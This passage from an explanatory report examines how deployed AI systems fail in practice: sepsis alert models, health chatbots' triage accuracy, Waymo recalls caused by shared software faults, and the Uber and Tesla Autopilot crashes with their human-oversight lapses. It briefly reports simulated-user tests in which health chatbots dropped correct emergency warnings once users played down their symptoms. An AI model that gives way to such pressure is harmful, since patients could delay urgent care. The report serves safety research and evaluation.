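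The feedback can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as when a sepsis alert prompts the orders that later count as signs of sepsis. Sepsis rates held steady at the four health systems that adopted Epic's revised model, but that does not rule out this effect, because all four had already used alerts from the original model. If both models prompt extra orders to a similar extent, replacing one with the other would not change the rate.

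Running a new model silently, with its scores hidden from staff, avoids the problem for as long as the trial lasts. Hospitals that already depend on alerts may not want to turn them off, which is why the four health systems did not run both models silently side by side. Hospitals can instead record who received an alert and what staff did next. But if every patient above the threshold gets an alert, the records contain no similar patients without one. A hospital could create a comparison group by withholding some alerts at random, ideally for patients near the threshold, where doctors are least sure that an alert helps.

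### From test questions to real users

Conditions also change when a chatbot moves from written test cases to public use. A test case usually lists the relevant symptoms in a clear order, but a worried person may leave out an important one. That person then has to decide whether to follow the advice, so the result that matters becomes their decision instead of the model's answer.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomised study of 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios, then said what might be wrong and where they would seek help. When tested without participants, the three language models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5%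 of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better than a control group that used its usual sources. Some participants gave the models incomplete information, and some did not use a correct suggestion. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* reports that average accuracy in published studies of deciding where to seek care was 58% to 70% for language models alone and 47% to 62% for people without help. A chatbot only slightly more accurate than its users cannot improve their decisions much, even if they follow all its advice, so there is less benefit to lose in use.

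In another randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people's triage accuracy was 54.8% before they used ChatGPT and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, an app that asks a structured series of questions, it rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. Although ChatGPT users' average accuracy barely changed, they became more cautious. They recognised more emergencies (90.9%, up from 68.2%, though this could be chance) and fewer cases that they could safely treat at home (8.1%, down from 16.3%). Of the participants who began with a wrong answer and received correct advice from Ada, only 37% changed to the right one.

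Tests of newer products have led to a dispute about how to measure their performance. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health service, in January 2026. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), the system recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

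Those 64 answers came from only four written cases covering two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned asthma. In a separate check of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system never underestimated the urgency. Its mistakes may therefore be concentrated in illnesses that look moderate but can worsen quickly.

The instructions in that test required a single letter from A to D and prohibited follow-up questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same four emergencies to six leading models in several formats.

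| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergency answers scored as not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

When questions were in patients' wording and answers were free text, all the errors were recommendations that the scoring placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many of these recommendations were in fact to be seen the same day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free-text answers depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported, so a test with one question and one answer cannot show what the patient would have done next.

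This makes the 52% figure a weaker estimate of real danger, but does not show that ChatGPT Health is safe. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models behind several chatbots, not that product, and used one version of each case instead of the original 16. ChatGPT Health had underestimated one in four emergencies on those versions. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed with the original study's conclusion that the asthma patient needed an emergency department at once, so some of the "errors" were disagreements between doctors.

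Another finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues is harder to attribute to the scoring. In one case, a 27-year-old patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the case described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger. Users can add many kinds of irrelevant detail, and a test with a fixed set of cases will include few of them.

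Other failures arise in longer conversations. *SIM-UT* (2026) describes tests with simulated users of three health chatbots in South Africa, Kenya and India. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies but withdrew the warning when the user played down the symptoms. The developers corrected this before releasing the revised safety software or expanding services already in use. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that, in borderline cases, comments from family or friends that minimised the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, although most of the changed answers were still medically acceptable.

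Simulated users are cheap and can repeat the same conversation thousands of times. This makes them good for finding faults, but they are less reliable as evidence that a chatbot works. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did not predict the failures that occurred with real people.

### One error in every car

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup's steerable wheels were at the rear and turned to one side, so it travelled at an angle and partly blocked the next lane. A Waymo car came up behind and hit it. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and hurt nobody, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024).

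Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) explains that the software mispredicted the pickup's movement because the two vehicles persistently faced different directions. This is a concept shift, because a truck's angle is normally a good guide to where it is heading, and here it was not. The situation was extremely rare, and Waymo had by then driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver. But the two collisions were not independent, because all 444 recalled cars had the same fault and any of them that came up behind the pickup might have hit it.

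When cars share software, a low average crash rate is weak evidence that many of them won't crash at once. Suppose 100 cars meet the same hazard. If each has its own driver with an independent 1% chance of crashing, we should expect one crash, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a million. If the cars share software, and there is a 1% chance that this software cannot handle the hazard, the expected number of crashes is still one, but there is a 99% chance of no crashes and a 1% chance of 100.

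Incidents in 2026 show that a shared fault can recur quickly. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway work zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

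Waymo said the cars may have failed to recognise the work zones or given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility is a fault in the specification that a change in conditions exposed, much like the priority rule behind the school bus violations. Better information about planned closures had not been enough, presumably because the cars still had to recognise cones on the road. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars in June. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026) does not mention any injuries from these incidents.

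Correcting shared software is also faster than changing the habits of several thousand human drivers. Waymo began installing the work-zone correction on 16 June and had finished by 29 June. A faulty update could spread just as quickly.

In medicine, too, hospitals that use the same model can share its errors. COVID-19 increased alerts from the original Epic model at several health systems within the same few weeks. Training the revised model locally makes its errors less uniform across hospitals, but every hospital still depends on the same design and inputs.

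### How well the defences work

The most direct defence is to keep a system inside conditions it can handle. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded section of road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed and drove on. The recall covered 3,791 cars. On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed their operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. Waymo was still developing a permanent repair when it filed the report in May.

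Such a restriction takes effect within hours and does not require a full understanding of the fault, but it does require a forecast. Rain can flood a road while a car is on its way, and on 22 May Claims Journal reported that Waymo had suspended its service in Atlanta because its cars had failed to handle floods. Restricting service also moves some of the danger elsewhere, since people who cannot get a robotaxi in heavy rain may drive themselves.

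Designers can also have a system detect unfamiliar inputs and stop or request help. The San Antonio incident shows that detection is not enough, because the car detected the hazard but responded wrongly. In the Thai clinics, by contrast, the system responded cautiously to more images than its designers had expected. In San Francisco, too many cars requested help at once. Developers therefore need to estimate how many requests would arrive on a very bad day, as well as on an average one.

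These detectors mostly detect changes in *p*(*x*) and are much weaker against concept shift, in which each input can look ordinary. Fever and fast breathing already appeared in a sepsis model's training data, but by April 2020 their usual cause had changed. The towed pickup may have looked like any other pickup at an angle. To detect such a change, the system has to compare its predictions with what happens next. A car can do this within a second by checking whether another vehicle has moved as predicted. A hospital may have to wait days for a diagnosis, and the model's own alerts may have influenced that diagnosis.

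A hospital can count alerts every day without knowing any diagnoses, and a rise from 9% to 21% in the share of patients with alerts would be obvious within weeks. The count shows that something has changed but not whether the model has become less accurate. It would also look normal if the model kept raising the usual number of alerts but for the wrong patients, so hospitals still need to check a sample of records by hand.

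Staged expansion limits the damage from a shared error by exposing only part of a fleet at first. It works well for errors that appear in common situations. If a new release went to 5% of a fleet that drives two million miles a week, those cars would cover 100,000 miles a week and soon meet plenty of school buses. But a fault that appears once in 10 million miles would take about 100 weeks to show up, and companies are unlikely to delay an update that long, especially if it repairs other faults.

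Expanding by location has a similar limit. A city or hospital can run a system under close supervision before relying on it, which should reveal lasting local differences, such as those between Michigan and MetroHealth, but not later changes. A sepsis model that passed a careful trial in January 2020 would have been used on very different patients by April, because of COVID-19.

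## Relying on people to catch the errors

Designers who cannot prevent every error often rely on a person to catch the rest. Uber put an operator in each test car, Tesla requires its customers to watch the road, and hospitals leave a nurse or doctor to decide how to respond to an alert. The specification then assumes that this person will pay attention. If the design is safe only when somebody notices an error in time, and people in that position often don't, the specification is wrong.

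Let *e* be the number of dangerous errors a driving system makes per mile, and *m* the share of them that the supervisor fails to correct:

uncorrected errors per mile = *e* × *m*

When a system makes fewer errors, the person supervising it can miss a larger share of them. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and its driver, who expects trouble, misses one error in 100. That leaves one uncorrected error every 100,000 miles. The system is then improved until it makes an error only once in 50,000 miles, but the driver now pays less attention and misses half of them. There is still one uncorrected error every 100,000 miles, although the system makes errors 50 times less often. These numbers are invented, but the effect is well documented. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB cited research from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring, and noted that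 people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail.

Researchers call it automation complacency when people monitor a system less closely than they should, usually because it has worked well so far. A driver who stops watching the road is an example. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's wrong advice even when other evidence contradicts it, as when a radiologist abandons a correct reading because the software disagrees.

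### The operator in Tempe

Uber's operator had to watch the road with her hands just above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, record unusual events on a tablet, and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB, she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. Earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

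The operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. A new tablet made recording simpler, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and she had no colleague beside her who might have objected to her using a phone.

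A camera in each car filmed the operator. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even these occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash. Uber therefore knew that some operators used their phones and could have found out how many, but it still designed the software to leave emergencies to a single operator.

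The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing causes, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. The company's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also served as safety manager despite having no background in safety.

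Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but they did charge the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. After the investigation, NTSB (2019) asked Arizona to require every company testing self-driving cars to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators.

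### Autopilot and the driver's attention

Uber paid and trained its operators to watch the road. Tesla gave a similar job to customers using Autopilot, a Level 2 system that steers within a lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead.

In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the highway, and the Tesla's driver died. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, told a Senate committee that Tesla had designed Autopilot for divided highways without cross traffic, but that the software let drivers switch it on wherever the lane markings were good enough (Sumwalt, 2019, *Highly Automated Vehicles*). In March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit another crossing lorry in Delray Beach, Florida, again on a road Autopilot wasn't designed for, and the car's driver died.

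After the Williston crash, the NTSB had already recommended that Tesla and other manufacturers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Five other companies described steps they were taking. Tesla replied that these limits did not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. NHTSA declined to develop a way to check that manufacturers had such restrictions, saying it would act if it found a defect.

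Restricting Autopilot to suitable roads would not have prevented the crash in Mountain View, California, in March 2018. A Model X was on a freeway, the kind of road Autopilot was meant for, when it steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier where an exit split off. The driver, who had been playing a game on his phone, died. His family's lawsuit was settled just before trial, according to a post on Marquette Law School's faculty blog.

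Tesla monitored drivers' attention using a poor proxy, torque, which is the slight turning force of a hand on the steering wheel. The car warned the driver if it detected none for too long. In Williston it had detected torque for only 2% of the time Autopilot was on. Sumwalt called the measure misleading even when a hand is on the wheel, because driving is mainly a visual task and the hand gives little indication of where the driver is looking. The NTSB asked six manufacturers to find better ways to sense attention, and Tesla was the only one that did not formally respond.

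Several Teslas on Autopilot also hit stopped emergency vehicles, including a fire engine in Culver City, California, in January 2018. NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021, after 11 such crashes. In 2022 it reported that, in crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible to the driver for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact on average. An attentive driver would have had plenty of time to react, but a driver who looked up only when Autopilot gave up control would have had too little time to understand the scene and brake. Whatever prevented the software from responding to the parked vehicles, the design relied on drivers to watch the road and brake in time.

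### The recall and the crashes that followed

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot. A software update made the warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers used the steering feature away from controlled-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The update still let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

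NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, summarises the agency's reasoning. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's controls did too little to keep drivers attentive, while its strong steering and ease of use encouraged them to trust it. The agency also thought the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to overestimate the system, and noted that competitors generally used words such as "assist".

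NHTSA opened a recall query as soon as it closed the case. It was concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the update and could easily reverse it, and that crashes had continued. In a letter to Tesla, the agency cited 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. As with Waymo's school bus violations, that count alone cannot show whether the crash rate had fallen.

Tesla has since promoted a more capable system, Full Self-Driving, which also needs constant supervision. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into 2.88 million cars with this system after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

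New cases were still appearing in late 2026. In June, NHTSA began examining a crash in which a Model 3 had hit a house in Texas and killed a resident. *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (TechSpot, 2026) reported that the driver told sheriff's deputies he had been using driver assistance. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported that, by Tesla's own data, a driver-assistance system was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified further cases in federal records. None of these reports alone shows that the software caused the crash. "Engaged" means only that the system was on, and the public records omit much of the evidence of how the car and its driver behaved.

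### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%, and ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. It was the first federal jury verdict about a fatal Autopilot crash, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

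Tesla had a serious defence. It told NPR that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that McGee had been speeding and overriding the system by pressing the accelerator (Michigan Public, *A lawsuit against Tesla and its driver-assistance technology goes to trial*, 2025). Drivers must enable the steering feature while parked, and they see a message to keep their hands on the wheel each time they use it. The owner's manual limits the feature to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". About a minute before the crash, the car displayed an alert that its cruise control would not brake while McGee was pressing the accelerator.

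McGee, the driver, admitted in testimony that he knew the car was not self-driving, that stopping at stop signs was his job, and that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, the car would take 11 seconds to cover that distance. But he also expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle, and said, "I trusted the technology too much" (Fortune, 2025).

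Some of the evidence against Tesla came from the car's own records. In three months of ownership, McGee had 23 "strikeouts", meaning the system locked him out of Autopilot for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car into park and back into drive, and switched Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. Tesla's system recorded all this but did not significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. The car detected the stop sign, the parked SUV, a pedestrian and the end of the road, but gave no audible warning. Autopilot shut down with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before the collision, when the car was about 46 metres away. A car at that speed needs roughly 48 metres to stop even if it brakes hard immediately, so the alert came too late to prevent the crash, though earlier braking would have reduced its force.

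The plaintiffs named three missing features: a restriction to suitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla's appeal, replies that none was standard in 2019 and that Florida judges a product by the state of the art when it was made. It adds that a car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it.

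That argument is good for braking but weaker for the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling Super Cruise, a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check that the driver was watching the road. These safeguards were unusual in 2019, but a large manufacturer had shown that they were feasible.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, further argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to justify punitive damages. A Florida appeals court had sided with Tesla on this issue in early 2025, ruling that the widow of the Delray Beach driver could not seek punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the federal appeal as pending,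 with its latest entry in July 2026.

### Too many alerts and too much trust

A driver on Autopilot may wait months for an error, while a hospital nurse may get dozens of warnings a day, most of which need no action. Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings because so many earlier ones were false or unimportant. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were correct, since an alert may warn about an interaction that the doctor already knows about and has planned for. The danger is that clinicians who are used to correctly dismissing alerts will dismiss an important one without reading it.

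In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) measured this among 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder during a visit, the clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when a larger share were repeats for the same patient. At Michigan, the original Epic sepsis model needed about eight alerts to find one patient with sepsis. A hospital that expects clinicians to respond carefully to every alert is therefore assuming much the same thing as Uber did.

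Even with fewer alerts, wrong advice can mislead the people who read it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, with a suggestion for each. The researchers had chosen the suggestions but presented them as coming from an AI system. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

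| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the advice was wrong. The experiment compared accuracy with wrong advice to accuracy with right advice. Right advice probably raised accuracy, so the gap between the two overstates the harm done by wrong advice. The advice was also wrong 30% of the time, and few hospitals would keep using software that made so many errors.

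In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023), 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of respiratory failure. Without AI, they were 73.0% accurate. Advice from an ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Some participants also saw a highlighted X-ray explaining the model's advice. With the biased model, their accuracy was still 9.1 points below the unaided level, and the small improvement over biased advice alone could have been due to chance. This matters because regulators and developers often propose explanations as the way for doctors to catch bad recommendations.

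Wrong advice may mislead people whether it comes from a machine or a person. For *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube and colleagues gave 265 physicians advice about chest X-rays, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Wrong advice lowered their accuracy under either label, even though the radiologists among them rated advice as poorer when it was labelled as AI. Telling doctors to be sceptical of AI may therefore do little to stop its errors from influencing them.

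### Whether skills fade

Human supervision also depends on people keeping the skills they need to notice mistakes. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examined whether doctors lost skill after four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on colonoscopy video. After the introduction, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used the software. The researchers compared how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in examinations without AI during the three months before and the three months after the introduction.

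| Period and method | Examinations | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of six percentage points in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suggested that doctors who get used to the software become less focused when they work without it.

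The fall in unaided detection could have other causes. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, about 74%, so doctors may have been more hurried, or the additional patients may have had fewer adenomas. Detection with AI was also three percentage points lower than before, although it should have been at least as high if doctors had only lost some of their unaided skill. That difference is small enough to be chance. The study compared two periods, but settling the question would require randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months. The result is weak evidence that skills declined, but it is a reason to monitor unaided performance.

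### Software that checks the clinician

Some of the best evidence for combining people and AI comes from a study in which AI checked clinicians' work, rather than the reverse. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, tested AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI language model to look for clinicians' mistakes. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 primary care clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, and clinicians were randomly assigned to work with or without the tool. Independent physicians then rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The researchers estimated that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits.

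The clinician examined the patient, wrote notes and made decisions as usual. The software reviewed the notes in the background at set points and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Green meant it had found no concern. Clinicians could choose whether to read a yellow comment. They had to open a red one before continuing, but could still overrule it. Because the clinician was doing the work, nobody had to watch for a rare failure most of the time. The design also limited alert fatigue by interrupting only for the most serious concerns.

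The software was not enough by itself. At first, clinicians ended more than a third of visits with a red signal unresolved. Penda then recruited colleagues to promote the tool, tracked how each clinician used it and gave feedback, and the share fell to about a fifth. Clinicians also triggered fewer red signals as the study went on. This suggests that they were learning from the tool, although they may have been learning to write notes that avoided red signals.

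The physicians judged written records, so better notes could account for some of the apparent improvement in care. Among patients whose clinician had the tool, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI staff were among the researchers. The study also did not measure how often clinicians followed the tool when it was wrong, the situation in which Dratsch and Jabbour found harm. Still, it shows that clinicians can benefit from an imperfect model when they form their own view first.

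A car could use the same arrangement. Automatic emergency braking leaves the driving to the person and intervenes only when a crash is close. The Volvo in Tempe had such a system, and Uber's software switched it off.

### Whether blaming the design excuses careless people

Tesla argued after the verdict that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", as Insurance Journal reported. This argument is moral as well as legal, because an adult who knows the rules and reaches for a phone at 62 mph has done something wrong, and calling the result a design failure can seem to excuse it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also worries that manufacturers will leave out helpful features if every misuse can lead to a huge award.

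Designers can plan for inattention without approving of it, just as road engineers put barriers beside cliffs without approving of speeding. If many drivers or operators predictably stop watching, their inattention is one of the conditions the system will be used in. Florida law already partly takes this approach. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief, one of its tests for a defective product is whether the product is as safe as ordinary buyers expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Blaming the design also doesn't clear the person of responsibility. The jury assigned McGee twice as much responsibility as Tesla, and the NTSB put the Tempe operator's inattention ahead of Uber's failings. Before the trial, Judge Bloom had reasoned that McGee's admission of unsafe driving did not automatically make him solely responsible (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over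 Fatal Model S Crash*).

The reply has limits, because inattention can be foreseeable without being the design's fault. People dropped phones in cars long before Autopilot, and drivers without it have run the same stop sign in Key Largo. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' experts, conceded that it would be speculative to say McGee would have left his phone alone in an ordinary car. The case against Tesla is more convincing about what happened after he became inattentive, particularly the 23 strikeouts. Cummings thought that the suspensions introduced by the 2023 recall would probably have kept him off Autopilot that day.

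A fair test of a company's responsibility is whether a different design, at a reasonable cost, would have made lapses rarer or less harmful. Uber clearly failed this test, since it already had the cameras and had previously used a second operator. Tesla's case is less clear, because its driver was overriding part of the system and had ignored many warnings. A driver who deliberately defeats a good attention monitor, for example by hanging a weight on the wheel to imitate a hand, would deserve most of the blame.

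Before relying on supervisors to catch errors, companies could also measure how often supervisors miss them. Airports do this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine and recording how many the staff notice. A radiologist's practice sessions at a hospital could include cases in which the AI's advice is known to be wrong. A carmaker could stage failures in a simulator or on a test track after several uneventful hours, because a driver who expects a failure in the first ten minutes will do much better than one who has stopped expecting any.

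## What accident and error records can show

Airports know how many fake weapons they inserted, but for most failures of self-driving cars and clinical AI, nobody knows the corresponding total. A collection of crashes, recalls and news stories can establish that a kind of failure happens, but not how often, because the number on record depends on three things:

recorded failures = miles driven × failures per mile × share of failures that somebody records

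A rise in recorded failures could come from any of the three. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), automated vehicles in the United States had about 9.4 incidents involving injury or damage per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. The distance they drove grew about 3.3 times over the same period, so the number of incidents nearly doubled even though the rate per mile fell. These figures are partly guesswork, because most companies do not publish their mileage. The paper estimated the total distance from Waymo's announced milestones and its assumed share of the market.

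A rate can also mislead if its numerator and denominator cover different things. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million automated miles, but it counts incidents from several states, including near misses, and miles only from California. The result is close to the 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers, but the paper warns against taking the comparison at face value.

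The share of failures that gets recorded varies greatly, and is probably higher where school buses carry cameras, as in Austin. The Tempe and San Francisco crashes became famous because they were severe and unusual, which makes them useful for finding design faults but poor guides to a typical robotaxi crash.

People who explain a failure often have a stake in how it is explained. Aviation has long required incident reports with analysed causes, but AI has no such general system, as Pittaras and McGregor pointed out. Self-driving car companies write their own crash descriptions. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify which vehicle struck the other, based on these descriptions. In 26 crashes, separate data fields on the point of contact indicated that the automated car struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification matched in only 7. Jang attributes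 the mismatch to how the companies framed the events, although the model's mistakes may account for some of it.

### What the crash reporting order collects

The crash reports collected under NHTSA's 2021 order are still the best public source on automated vehicle crashes. At first the order covered almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 raised the property damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, so a fall in reports after that date may reflect the new threshold rather than better driving. The amendment also removed the ZIP code of the crash from the form, but NHTSA restored it in September 2025. The order still does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive.

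In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that companies had redacted part of nearly every crash description and blacked out some entirely. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a typical one from July 2026. In Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then struck a stationary Waymo car. The cyclist was seriously injured. The report gives the time to the minute, but the day and street names are hidden, which makes the report harder to match with a police report.

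Simply counting rows in the files can also be misleading. Companies file updates, and two companies may report the same crash, so Teoh and colleagues had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 incidents. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A search for crashes with no operator therefore returns almost only Waymo's. Jang found 455 Waymo crashes this way and one from another company.

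Tow-aways can also be a misleading measure of severity. In Jang's data, only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes and only the other vehicle in 159. The automated cars were not necessarily worse damaged, because a fleet may send a tow truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, perhaps because of a broken sensor. Counting every tow as a sign of severity made reversing crashes appear to make up about ten times the share of crashes that they do among human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the severe group.

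### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo is the only large operator that publishes enough mileage for a comparison with human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. The table shows crashes per million miles. The ranges in the last column are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the crash counts, treating the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Range |
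|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

These counts include every crash in which a Waymo car was hit or hit something, whoever was at fault. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. The figure for serious injuries is the least certain, because it rests on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that the benchmark predicts. Waymo confirms these injuries from police reports and leaves a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report. Two more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

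The confidence intervals account only for chance, and the choice of benchmark may matter more. Waymo's benchmark uses police-reported crashes in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo also corrects for underreporting, assuming that police never hear of 32% of human injury crashes, while the company reports nearly all of its own. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

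### Independent checks

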